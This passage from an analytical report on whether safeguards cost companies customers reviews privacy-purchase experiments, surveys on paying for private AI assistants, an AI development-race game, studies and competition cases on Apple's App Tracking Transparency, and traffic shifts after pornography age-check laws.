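The equal-price result is more surprising, because the more private option, Cologne, charged no extra and buyers still showed no clear preference for it. With only 32 buyers, the data would fit a true share for Cologne of anywhere from about 36% to 69%, so the experiment may have missed a moderate preference for privacy. When asked, three quarters of all participants said they had a very strong interest in data protection. Among the equal-price buyers who expressed a clear view, all 13 who chose Frankfurt and 11 of the 16 who chose Cologne were dissatisfied with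 the shop's privacy practices. The Cologne form may not have seemed private enough to be worth choosing.

### Why the shopping experiments disagree

Neither real money nor extra effort explains the difference, since shoppers in both experiments kept what they saved and ordering from the more private shop took no longer. The price gap was somewhat larger in Berlin, but that cannot explain the even split when prices were equal.

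The visibility of privacy information better explains the difference between the Pittsburgh and Berlin results. In Pittsburgh, shoppers saw a comparative privacy score next to each price. In Berlin, they had to notice one question on an order form, compare it with a question on another form and decide whether the difference mattered. Beresford and colleagues deliberately avoided drawing attention to privacy, and one of them also stresses how prominent the Pittsburgh ratings were in a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper. A company that collects less data without publicising it is more like the Cologne branch in the Berlin experiment than a Pittsburgh shop rated with four green boxes.

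The two experiments also differed in whom they recruited and what they counted as privacy. The Pittsburgh rating covered practices such as whether a shop shared personal details and let customers leave its mailing list. Many people may care more about those practices than about telling a retailer their income. Threatpost reported that purchase experiments for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, came closer to the Berlin result. It is hard to observe many real purchases, and the ENISA field trial produced only 139 transactions from more than 2,300 participants.

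Neither shopping experiment can show how much an established brand would gain from a safeguard. Tsai and colleagues used shops that participants didn't know, because familiar names might have influenced their choices. The Berlin branches belonged to the same retailer. Unlike messaging apps, batteries and DVDs also don't become more useful when more people use them.

### Small incentives and small obstacles

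Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, studied a choice in which effort mattered, rather than a price difference between a safe seller and a careless one. Their experiment, first reported in 2017, was part of the introduction of a digital wallet to thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers randomly changed the order in which students saw the available wallets and offered some students small rewards for giving up private information.

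The order affected which wallet students adopted, and their choices often contradicted their stated privacy preferences. According to Stanford News (2017), even free pizza could outweigh those preferences. Small incentives also sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. Giving students more information about the trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated preferences.

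That last finding qualifies the Pittsburgh result. Information helped when it was a simple score that let people compare sellers as they were buying, but an explanation of the trade-offs left the MIT students with the same small obstacles. Athey and colleagues also found that reassuring but irrelevant information made students more willing to give up data. This is worse for a careful company, because a rival without the safeguard may be able to keep its customers by reassuring them, which costs much less than the safeguard.

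The experiment also suggests that a safeguard reaches far more people if it is on by default. Even a small obstacle may stop people from finding and turning on a protective setting they want, and the same reluctance to make an effort makes them less likely to turn off one that is already on. This helps predict how many people will have the protection, but it is little help in predicting how many new customers the company will attract.

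### What people would pay for a more private AI service

Surveys about AI produce much larger sums than the 60 cents in Pittsburgh. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US adults who used AI assistants. Each respondent chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans and could reject both. The plans differed in monthly price and in whether people reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers included sponsored content.

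Zou estimated how much each feature changed the chance that someone would choose a plan, and divided that by the effect of a one-dollar increase in price. On this measure, avoiding human review was worth $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers $6.46 and avoiding training $2.97. The value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for non-sensitive tasks to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. A company may therefore gain less from a safeguard against training, the subject of much of the policy debate, than from a promise that its staff won't read users' conversations.

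These figures probably overstate what a company could charge. Nobody had to pay for a real subscription, and Zou's calculation leaves out the choices in which people rejected both plans. The survey also showed people the privacy features directly, although about 60% of them did not know whether their own assistant trained on their conversations. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies used their data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Participants named price as the main reason for 38% of their choices, more than any privacy feature. Zou works at the company Profound.

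*Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, reports another choice experiment, with 1,989 people in the United States. Privacy again affected demand, across uses ranging from office help to romance. Making the service free raised interest sharply, though less for friendship and romance.

Surveys can make people look even more protective of their data. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Americans said they would not give a chatbot their search history, email or the data on their devices in return for personalised features, even ones worth $200. They were willing to share only their chatbot history.

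Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, used real money to test whether people would trade personal information for a better product. They offered 610 people recruited online a choice between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised one worth 35, with 50 coins equal to one dollar. To get the personalised basket, people had to give the AI system three pieces of personal information. If that information leaked to a seller's pricing algorithm, they would be charged 30 coins more in a later purchase.

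Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. A comparison group faced the same possible loss from a random surcharge instead of a leak, which made it possible to separate dislike of a privacy breach from dislike of losing money.

When people knew the exact risk, about half chose personalisation, whether or not the risk came from a leak. When the risk was vague, 56% chose it in the group without a privacy threat, compared with 42% of those sharing their preferences and 34% of those sharing their age, gender and income range. The difference between the two sharing groups could easily be due to chance. Vagueness therefore hurt the AI service mainly when privacy was at stake. A company might win customers by having someone trustworthy measure its risk, even if it could not immediately reduce that risk.

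The researchers then let participants bid for a label that would remove the danger in a second round. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Participants therefore had no reason to bid more or less than the label was worth to them. Those who had used personalisation bid 17.7 coins on average, and those who had refused it bid 13.6.

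No participant should have bid more than 15 coins, because the standard basket was risk-free and worth only 15 coins less. Erlei and colleagues take the bids as a sign of strong demand for transparency, and suggest that paying for verified labels need not put a company at a disadvantage. The bids may be weaker evidence than that, because participants could bid anything from 0 to 30 coins, and someone who just picked the middle would have bid 15. Bids were also much the same in the group that faced an ordinary surcharge, so participants were apparently paying mostly to avoid uncertainty about a loss, whatever its cause. Actual leaks mattered more, since participants in the two privacy groups raised their bids by roughly 3 to 4 coins after learning that their data had leaked, while people who had lost the surcharge lottery hardly changed theirs.

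The sums were also small (17.7 coins is about 35 cents), and the label was always accurate. Real privacy labels sometimes misdescribe what an app does, as Erlei and colleagues note of Apple's. Buyers who have learned to distrust labels may not pay for an accurate one.

Trust in a company also takes longer to develop than an online experiment lasts. In Zou's survey, 41% of people who knew of the assistant Claude but did not use it ranked it among their three most trusted, compared with 76% of its users. Using Claude may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it. The survey cannot be used to separate these explanations, but the difference matters to a company hoping a safeguard will gradually win over customers.

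All of these experiments concern safeguards that protect the buyer. None estimates what people would pay for a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests. The externality argument suggests they would pay much less for that than for safeguards that protect themselves.

### Volunteers in a development race

A careful company has to consider what its rivals will do as well as how buyers will respond. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online volunteers play two companies developing a technology. Han also co-wrote *To regulate or not*, which simulated a similar race. The main analysis of the experiment covers 338 people, 44% of them South African.

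In each round, both players chose between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. If both moved safely, each earned 1 point, and if both moved unsafely, each earned 2. If their moves differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

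Unsafe moves could cause a setback only for a player who won or tied, and that player then lost everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of unsafe moves multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%.

The rules made a little recklessness very attractive. For a race of nine rounds, the expected length, they imply these average earnings per player:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against an always-safe rival | Unsafe moves observed from round two |
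|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 103.0 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 99.4 | 56% |

Players face a collective action problem when the maximum risk is 60% or 90%. Two players who always move unsafely do much worse than two careful ones, but a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who never makes one. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that single move carries only a one-in-ten chance of a setback.

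Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: players would make fewer unsafe moves at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither. The first prediction may have failed because raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% hardly changes the reward for a single unsafe move.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players moved unsafely more often. That comparison is weak because the groups took part at different times and came from different places. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences in risk no longer had a statistically clear effect.

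The more interesting results came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not committed to testing. When a player had just made a safe move, the odds that their next move would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just moved unsafely rather than safely (coefficient 0.607). For example, if such a player had a 50% chance of moving unsafely after the opponent's safe move, the chance would be about 65% after an unsafe one.

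This association was weaker in the type of model the researchers had preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race. The coefficient in that model was 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times as high, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction to an opponent may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the figures as the causal effect of one move on the next.

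The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe move. That result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded players' first-round choices. Among players who had just moved unsafely, the estimated chance of doing so again rose slightly with their lead. Averaged over all situations, position had no clear effect.

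If players really were reacting to each other, a company that ships safeguards first has some reason to hope its rival will follow, because safe moves would encourage safe replies just as unsafe moves encourage unsafe ones. But players still made unsafe moves more than half the time, and a company that waited for its rival to copy it could lose the race first.

Unlike real companies, the players had no board to convince, customers to lose or regulator to fear, and they could not sign an agreement with each other. Boards and regulators might restrain a company that wants to cut corners, but investors might encourage it. Setbacks in the game hurt only the winner, so the experiment does not cover accidents that harm the public. Each player also saw the opponent's move after every round. Companies can see whether a rival has added an age check or a consent prompt, but they can rarely see how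 long it spent testing a model, so this kind of imitation is most likely with visible safeguards.

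## Apple's tracking prompt as a natural experiment

In 2021, Apple imposed a safeguard, its App Tracking Transparency (ATT) rule, on every other company in its app store. Researchers have compared iPhones with Android phones, and companies that relied heavily on tracking with those that did not, to estimate what a safeguard costs in a real market.

### How the prompt works

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a random code unique to the device. Before ATT, apps could read it by default. In *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who sees a Nike advertisement on a Meta service such as Instagram, taps it and buys shoes in Nike's app. Nike would send Meta a record of the purchase with the identifier attached. Meta could then match the purchase to the advertisement and use that information to decide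 who else to show the advertisement to.

Apple announced the new rule in June 2020, postponed it after developers objected, and introduced it with the iOS 14.5 update on April 26, 2021. Apple's *Explore App Tracking Transparency*, a talk for developers, sets out the procedure:

1. An app that wants to track its user asks the operating system to display Apple's prompt.
2. The standard prompt reads "Allow [app name] to track your activity across other companies' apps and websites?" The developer can add a short explanation but cannot change the question.
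3. The user chooses "Allow" or "Ask App Not to Track".
4. If the user agrees, the app can read the identifier. Otherwise it receives a row of zeros, and the developer may not get round the refusal by matching email addresses or other details instead.
5. The system remembers the answer, and the app cannot ask again unless the user deletes and reinstalls it.

Users can also block all tracking requests in the phone's settings. Apple bars developers from withholding features from people who refuse, and it can remove apps that break the rules from the App Store.

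Apple defines tracking as linking an app's data with other companies' data to target or measure advertising, or passing data to a data broker. A company can therefore combine data from its own apps without showing the prompt. This exemption helps companies that own many popular services the most. UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet* points out that Meta can still follow people across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and that Google can do the same across search, YouTube, Gmail and Maps.

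Early reports suggested that 80% to 85% of people who saw the prompt refused. *Opt-In to Innovation?* (Nowak, Janssen and Figge, 2025) cites industry figures that put consent at about 16% in May 2021 and 34% in 2023. By early 2026 it had reached 38%, according to Adjust, an analytics company cited in *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (PPC Land, 2026). Consent varies by type of app, from 37% for games to 7% for educational apps. Even at the highest of these averages, most people refuse, whereas before ATT an app could track anyone who had not turned tracking off in the settings.

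### Comparing iPhones with Android phones

Android phones also have an advertising identifier, but on most of them it remains visible by default, and blocking it takes several hard-to-find steps. Android can therefore serve as a comparison group for a difference-in-differences estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new iPhone apps fell from 1,000 a month to 800 after ATT, while new Android apps fell from 1,000 to 900. Whatever caused the Android drop of 100 probably affected iPhone apps too, so the method attributes only the remaining 100 of the iPhone drop to ATT.

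Comparing iPhone with Android isolates the effect of App Tracking Transparency (ATT) only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Researchers can check whether the groups followed the same trend before ATT, but not whether they would have kept following it. The comparison also assumes that ATT had no effect on Android, which is doubtful. If advertisers moved money from iPhone users to Android users, Android developers gained, and the comparison exaggerates the damage on iPhones. If a developer with apps in both stores redesigned both because of ATT, the comparison misses part of the effect.

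App Tracking Transparency (ATT) is easier to study than most privacy laws. Aridor and colleagues contrast it with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, under which companies wrote their own consent requests and did not always comply. Under ATT, every app had to use the same prompt, and Apple could enforce the rule. However, ATT's starting date is imprecise because people took weeks to install the update. Installations jumped about five weeks after the launch, when Apple began encouraging people to update.

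### What online shops lost

Online shops sell to owners of both kinds of phone, so Aridor and colleagues needed other comparisons to estimate what ATT cost them. They first compared two kinds of advertising campaign on Meta's services. Conversion-optimised campaigns target people likely to buy something on the advertiser's own site, and Meta needs data from that site to identify them well. Click-optimised campaigns target people likely to tap the advertisement, whom Meta can identify from its own data. ATT should therefore mainly harm conversion-optimised campaigns.

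Click-through rates in the affected campaigns fell by 37%, according to the published version by Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025). In the 2024 version, the drop was about 5 clicks for every 1,000 times an ad appeared, from a starting level of 14. The researchers compared campaigns by the same advertiser, so differences in advertisers' size or quality cannot explain the result.

They measured clicks because ATT had made the purchase figures unreliable. Once many iPhone users refused tracking, Meta could no longer see some of the purchases that followed its ads, so recorded sales would have dropped even if real sales had not. Meta could still count clicks because they happen on its own services.

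Advertisers responded by moving some of their budgets. The 2024 version estimated that Google gained roughly 5 percentage points of advertising spending, while TikTok gained nothing. Google's range of services gave it plenty of data that ATT did not affect. UCLA Anderson Review, summarising the later version, reports that Meta's share fell by 4.4%.

To see whether shops lost sales, Aridor and colleagues ranked them by the share of their revenue that came from visits through Facebook and Instagram in the year before ATT, then compared the top half with the bottom half. Revenue in the top half fell by 8% to 40% relative to the bottom half, depending on the method. Smaller firms had most of the decline, which the researchers attributed mainly to a loss of new customers in the 2024 version of the paper.

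The range replaces the 2024 version's single figure of 39%, which many people still quote. That version used data on 1,801 retailers' websites and 2,442 advertisers. The published version uses 773 online retailers and 1,221 advertisers, according to University of Hamburg Business School's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* (2025). One of the researchers, Maximilian Kaiser, is also director of data science at Grips Intelligence, which supplied the retail data.

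There is reason to doubt the upper end of the range, a 39% loss of revenue. In the 2024 data, the median retailer earned only about 1% of its revenue from visits directly from Facebook or Instagram, and 95% of retailers earned 18% or less. About nine in ten firms in the "more dependent" half would therefore have lost less than a fifth of their revenue if all those visits had stopped. A 39% loss is possible only if Meta's advertisements brought in many more customers than the visit data show, or if something else was hurting the same firms. The first explanation is plausible, because people often see an advertisement and later reach the shop through a search engine. The researchers also found no sign that the two groups' revenues were diverging before ATT. Even so, a loss nearer 8% fits the visit data better.

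It is also unclear what fell. The published abstract refers to revenue, but the summaries from Hamburg and UCLA describe a decline of about 37% in revenue growth. A firm whose growth slowed by 37%, from 10% a year to 6.3%, would still be selling more than before. On either reading the estimates are relative, and some of the customers that Meta-dependent shops lost may have bought from their competitors. Multiplying the percentage by the number of online shops therefore would not give the total cost of ATT.

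### What happened to apps

In *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (2026), Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues compared Apple's App Store with Google Play. Their data, which they presented at a US Federal Trade Commission conference in March 2026, covered every app in both stores over 18 months around the launch of ATT. They counted how many apps entered and left each category. To study how individual apps changed, they matched iPhone apps with Android apps of similar age, type and popularity.

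They measured each effect's size with Cohen's d, which divides the effect by the overall variability of the outcome. They treated values between −0.3 and 0.3 as economically trivial.

| Outcome | Change on iPhones relative to Android | Cohen's D |
|---|---|---|
| New apps | About 16% fewer | −0.380 |
| Apps withdrawn | About 7% more | 0.299 |
| Chance that an app was updated in a given month | 0.7 percentage points lower (average 6.8%) | −0.036 |
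| Advertising tools in an app | 0.09 fewer (average 1.09) | −0.157 |
| Payment tools in an app | 0.01 more (average 0.54) | 0.048 |

The drop in new apps is larger than the researchers' own threshold for a trivial effect, and the rise in withdrawals is just below it. Cheyre and colleagues reply that the number of new apps fell sharply when ATT arrived but recovered a few weeks later. They see this as a period of adjustment rather than a lasting loss of interest among developers. In their June 2026 revision, they again conclude that the number of apps rebounded quickly, and they attribute the initial decline to fewer new apps rather than more withdrawals.

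That reasonably answers the worry that ATT permanently discouraged developers. But the 0.3 threshold is generous, because an outcome that varies a lot from app to app can change noticeably without crossing it. For example, updates fell by about a tenth of their average rate, yet the Cohen's d for that change is close to zero.

Some developers seem to have adapted better than others. Relative to Android, existing iPhone apps received slightly fewer new ratings, which the researchers used as a rough measure of downloads. Apps launched after ATT received slightly more in their first month than apps launched earlier had. Developers who offered their apps in both stores were also less likely to hold back or withdraw than those who used only one.

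Nowak and colleagues found signs that the loss of tracking made some developers work harder. They compared iPhone apps that contained code from advertising networks with those that did not, and used a language model to identify updates that added features or content. Such updates became less frequent in both groups after Apple's announcement, but the decline was smaller, or even reversed, among apps that relied on advertising. Their developers may have been trying to make up for lost income.

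A stricter rule than ATT may have the opposite effect and discourage investment. Nowak and colleagues describe earlier research showing that developers released fewer new features after Google banned targeted advertising in Android children's games in 2019. ATT left developers with some targeted advertising, so they had more reason to keep investing.

Developers lost advertising income under ATT. Nowak and colleagues cite US figures from *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, by Kraft, Skiera and Koschella. The share of iPhone advertising views that advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18% in about a year, and a trackable view sold for 51% more than an untrackable one. If an untrackable view sold for $1, the average view sold for $1.37 before ATT and $1.09 afterwards, a fall of about 20%. This is close to the 21% fall in advertising revenue that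 Nowak and colleagues give.

The number of apps can stay stable despite these losses. Keeping an app in the store costs little, so a developer who earns a fifth less from advertising may accept the loss, and many apps never depended on advertising. Cheyre and colleagues did not observe developers' profits.

The results of Cheyre and colleagues do not contradict those of Aridor and colleagues. Cheyre and colleagues state that they did not study advertisers, and Aridor and colleagues did not study whether people still had good apps to choose from. A small shoe company that finds its customers through Instagram is an advertiser and may not have an app. If its advertisements stop working, its sales fall, but the number of apps in the App Store stays the same. Together, the two studies suggest that most of the lasting harm was to businesses that bought targeted advertising, with much less to the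 supply of apps.

Apple itself bore little of this cost. Users who refuse tracking keep all of an app's features, so the prompt adds only a single tap, and no iPhone app could attract users by tracking them without the prompt. ATT is therefore good evidence of what a gatekeeper can impose on others, but not of whether a company would keep a safeguard that drove away its own customers.

### Whether Google followed

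Google was Apple's most important rival here, since it controls Android much as Apple controls the iPhone. It earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it had a strong reason not to copy ATT.

Google's alternative was the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools meant to let companies target and measure advertising without tracking individuals. Google announced it in 2019 for its Chrome browser. In January 2020 it said that within two years Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies, small files that let advertisers recognise a browser on many websites. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox were already blocking many of these cookies. In February 2022 Google announced a version of the Privacy Sandbox for Android, but said it would keep the existing advertising system for at least two more years while it developed the replacement.

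Google then postponed the end of third-party cookies several times. In July 2024 it abandoned the plan and proposed letting users choose instead, and in April 2025 it decided not to add a separate prompt for that choice. In October 2025 it retired the Privacy Sandbox name and most of the project's tools, in both Chrome and Android.

Commercial reluctance is an obvious explanation, but competition law also played a part. The UK's competition authority had supervised the Chrome plan since 2022, because websites and advertisers feared that losing cookies would make them more dependent on Google's own data. Many also disliked the replacement tools. Google would have faced some of this resistance even if it had wanted to follow Apple.

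More than five years after its launch, ATT has become neither an industry norm nor a legal minimum. Google gained advertising business from Meta while leaving its own identifier on by default. PPC Land reports that German data protection authorities welcome ATT but do not think the law requires it.

### Whether the prompt favoured Apple

Apple may have had commercial motives for ATT. It often takes a commission on in-app payments but generally receives no share of developers' advertising revenue. It also sells its own ads in the App Store. A rule that made other companies' advertising less effective could therefore be a way to raise rivals' costs.

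Developers' behavior gives little support to the theory that Apple used ATT to push them from advertising to payments, on which it earns a commission. Their use of payment tools hardly rose, and a four-year study by the economist Reinhold Kesler, as described by PPC Land, found that ATT made an app only 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price.

The case against Apple's advertising business is stronger because Apple used a different prompt for itself. When ATT began, Apple's own personalised ads were on by default. In September 2021 it started asking permission for them, but its prompt referred to "personalised ads" instead of tracking, explained the benefits and made the option to agree more prominent.

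*ATT vs. Personalized Ads* (Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compared the ATT design with Apple's own design, using 11,000 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom who said they used iPhones. Each person saw one randomly chosen design that appeared to come from a randomly chosen company. The companies included Apple, Facebook, Nike and several news and delivery services. Of the people shown the ATT design, 13% said they would agree, compared with 25% of those shown Apple's own design.

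The gap was wider among people who had said they liked personalised advertisements, so the ATT prompt did more than help people act on a dislike of them. It also made people 9.2 percentage points more likely to believe, mistakenly, that agreeing would give the company access to their location.

Participants were answering a survey, and their choices did not affect what happened to anyone's data. Two of the five researchers worked for Meta and had a financial interest in it, and another had previously consulted for it, although Meta did not fund the study. The difference between the designs is still credible because participants were randomly assigned to them. But the word "track", the layout and the order of the buttons all changed at once, so the study cannot separate the effect of the word from the effects of the other changes.

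Apple's own advertising does not combine data from different companies, which may justify describing it differently, so a large difference in consent does not by itself prove that Apple acted unfairly. Some critics dispute the extent of that distinction. Mobile Dev Memo's *Apple forced to restructure ATT* argues that Apple learns what people buy in other companies' apps because it processes the payments, and that it calls its use of this information "personalisation".

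### The competition cases

European competition authorities have mostly accepted that Apple may protect privacy more strictly than the law requires. They object to how Apple applied the rule to other companies.

France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over its tracking prompt, ATT. It found that the way Apple ran ATT between April 2021 and July 2023 made consent needlessly complicated and put smaller publishers at a disadvantage. Many apps already had to ask for consent under data protection law, so their users faced two requests for much the same thing. The University of Hamburg Business School says the authority used research by Aridor and colleagues to reject Apple's argument that ATT had not harmed advertisers. The authority did not order specific changes to the prompt. Italy fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025, also over the double request.

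Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took longer but obtained more. In February 2025 it gave a preliminary view that Apple might be favouring its own services. It closed the case in August 2026 after Apple offered binding commitments, without fining Apple or finding that it had broken the law. *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach* (2026), a press release from ZAW, an advertising association that had helped bring the complaint, overstates the authority's view by describing it as a clear finding. ZAW also complains that the commitments do not go far enough.

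Apple has to remove the warning hand symbol and the word "tracking" from the prompt, and make the prompt's wording and layout more like those of Apple's own request. Developers will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, instead of a sentence or two. They may also combine the prompt with the request that data protection law requires, so that users answer only once. An independent trustee will monitor the commitments for seven years.

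The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said it was not trying to maximize the rate of consent. He said Apple may exceed the legal minimum as long as it does not treat its own services better than its competitors'. On that principle, a gatekeeper can keep a strict safeguard if it holds its own services to a comparable standard.

Apple has consistently denied that ATT is unfair (Mendes, *iOS 27.2 lets developers use an alternative App Tracking Transparency prompt*, 2026). In October 2025 it blamed "intense lobbying efforts" for the cases and warned that it might have to withdraw ATT in Europe (MacRumors, *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe*, 2025). It did not withdraw ATT. When the German case ended, Apple still called the old prompt "clear, easy-to-understand and effective" and said German data protection authorities agreed (Cyprus Mail, *Apple to change app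 data consent rules, German regulator says*, 2026). It said it had accepted the changes so it could keep offering the tool in Europe.

In September 2026 Apple told developers that the new prompt would be compulsory in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania from the iOS 27.2 update, and optional in the rest of the European Union. Rijo (2026) reports in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* that Apple's sample version asks for permission to "link" activity with other companies' data and offers "Allow" and "Reject". Apps throughout the European Union will be able to ask again a year after the user's last answer, unless the user has blocked all such requests.

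Mobile Dev Memo expects the changes to raise consent noticeably in Europe and thinks the United States is unlikely to adopt them. Researchers could then compare the five countries with the United States, where the old prompt remains. A large rise in consent would suggest that Apple's wording had caused many of the earlier refusals. But the comparison could not isolate the effect of the wording, because developers will also be able to explain themselves at length and repeat the question.

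## Where users go when only some services add age checks or content limits

Apple could impose its tracking prompt on every iPhone app, but no company has that much power over the open web. A website that checks its visitors' ages competes with sites that don't, and visitors can easily switch to those sites even where the law requires every site to check.

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age, from asking for a date of birth to estimating age from a face or inspecting an identity document. Pornography sites provide the best evidence of how it affects competition, because researchers have measured their traffic in detail and the big sites offer similar free videos, so visitors lose little by switching.

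### Searches in American states with age-check laws

On January 1, 2023, Louisiana began requiring sites with more than a third pornographic content to verify that visitors are adults. More than 20 other states have since passed similar laws. The two biggest sites responded differently. Pornhub, owned by Aylo, added an age check in Louisiana but blocked all visitors from nearly every other state with such a law. XVideos, based in the Czech Republic, changed nothing, and states have found it hard to enforce their laws against a foreign company.

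*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used this split to measure displacement with data from Google Trends, which scores a search term's popularity each week on a scale where 100 is its peak. The researchers estimated what searches in each state would have looked like without the law using synthetic control, a method related to difference-in-differences. It builds a comparison group from states with no such law in force to match the affected state's past. The researchers registered four predictions before the main analysis, although they had already seen the pattern in Louisiana.

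All four predictions held. The table shows the sum of the weekly differences between actual and expected searches, so 100 points equal one week of searching at peak level. A VPN, or virtual private network, is software that can make a computer appear to be in another state or country.

| Search term | First month | First three months | Three-month change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −139.7 points | −439.9 points | −51% |
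| XVideos | +137 points | +362.1 points | +48.1% |
| VPN | +94.8 points | +173.3 points | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +30 points | +45.3 points | +4.3% |

The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same changes for Pornhub, XVideos and VPNs. The pattern also held across 3,200 variations of the analysis. Texas provides a further check because a legal challenge delayed its law. Searches for Pornhub there fell only after the courts let the law take effect and Pornhub left the state.

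Each percentage measures the change in searches for a term relative to that term's own starting level, so XVideos did not necessarily gain as many visitors as Pornhub lost. Search data also excludes people who type in a site's address, and it does not distinguish minors from adults. More than half of the extra VPN searches came in the first month, but VPN use may not have fallen afterward, because people who have installed a VPN have no reason to keep searching for one.

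The 51% fall is also mostly the effect of a block, since Pornhub checked ages only in Louisiana. Its owner confirmed that traffic there fell by 80%, according to an article carried by CCStartup, even though the state's check requires relatively little of users. Many residents have a digital identity card, and the site learns only that they are over 18. Some of the visitors missing from the Louisiana figures were probably using VPNs, which would have made them appear to be elsewhere.

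### Following the same people before and after

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, could see those VPN users because their data came from Comscore, a measurement company that knows which state its panel members live in even when they use a VPN. The data covered browsing on about 550,000 American adults' computers and phones from 2022 to 2024. The researchers compared people in states that Pornhub had blocked with people in states where it was still available, from 16 weeks before each block to eight weeks after.

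Of every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 leading adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never added restrictions. People still spent another 30 on the restricted sites, which Brown and colleagues attribute to VPNs. They moved ten to unrestricted sites, almost all to XVideos and its sister site XNXX, and stopped spending the last ten on adult sites.

The restricted sites lost about 40% of their users' time, and half of that time went to rivals. The unrestricted sites gained about 21%, much less than the 48% rise in searches for XVideos. Searches probably overstate the gain because new visitors are more likely than regular ones to search for a site.

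The VPN estimate is the least reliable of these numbers, because it counts all the time people still spent at restricted sites as VPN use. This is reasonable for Pornhub, where time fell by 54%, because nobody in a blocked state could get in without disguising their location. But Pornhub accounts for only about 14 of the 30 hours. Some of the other restricted sites let in adults who proved their age, and Brown and colleagues count those visitors as VPN users too. They consider the error small because Pornhub accounted for the "vast majority" of time at restricted sites, but their figures put its share at 59% and imply that time at the other restricted sites fell by only about a fifth. They also classified sites partly by checking them in May 2026, so some sites may have added restrictions after the browsing data ended.

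The panel also does not record private browsing, and 87% of its devices are desktop computers, whereas Pornhub says 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. It contains no children, whom the laws are meant to protect. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop visiting adult sites than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, but desktop use fell more in households with children than in those without. Brown and colleagues consider the evidence on minors inconclusive.

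### Britain after July 2025

The United Kingdom has required pornography sites to carry out strict age checks since July 25, 2025, and most of the biggest sites complied. Figures from the traffic analysts Similarweb, reported by DIGIT, show that UK traffic to both Pornhub and XVideos fell by 47% between July 24 and August 8. By contrast, XVideos had gained users in American states where it ignored age-check laws.

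Other kinds of service lost far less traffic. Visits to OnlyFans, where people mostly pay to follow particular performers, fell by a little over 10%. X and Reddit also introduced age checks and had no comparable drop. A subscriber to one performer cannot get the same thing from another site, and people use X and Reddit for many things besides pornography. Many social media services also ask for proof of age only when someone tries to open restricted material, so most of their users may never encounter the check. The data cover two weeks of summer traffic and have no comparison group, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations, but all of them fit the idea that switching costs and network effects protect a service that makes access harder.

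Pornhub says its UK visitors have fallen by 77% since age checks began, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. Some of those people were still visiting through VPNs. The BBC quotes a security researcher who said that downloads from at least one VPN provider rose by 1,800%, but without a starting number that figure is less useful than the regulator Ofcom's estimates of daily VPN users. Those rose from about 650,000 before the checks to 1.5 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 in November, according to TechNadu's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage and Drop in Porn*. The lasting increase was about 250,000 people, less than a third of the initial jump.

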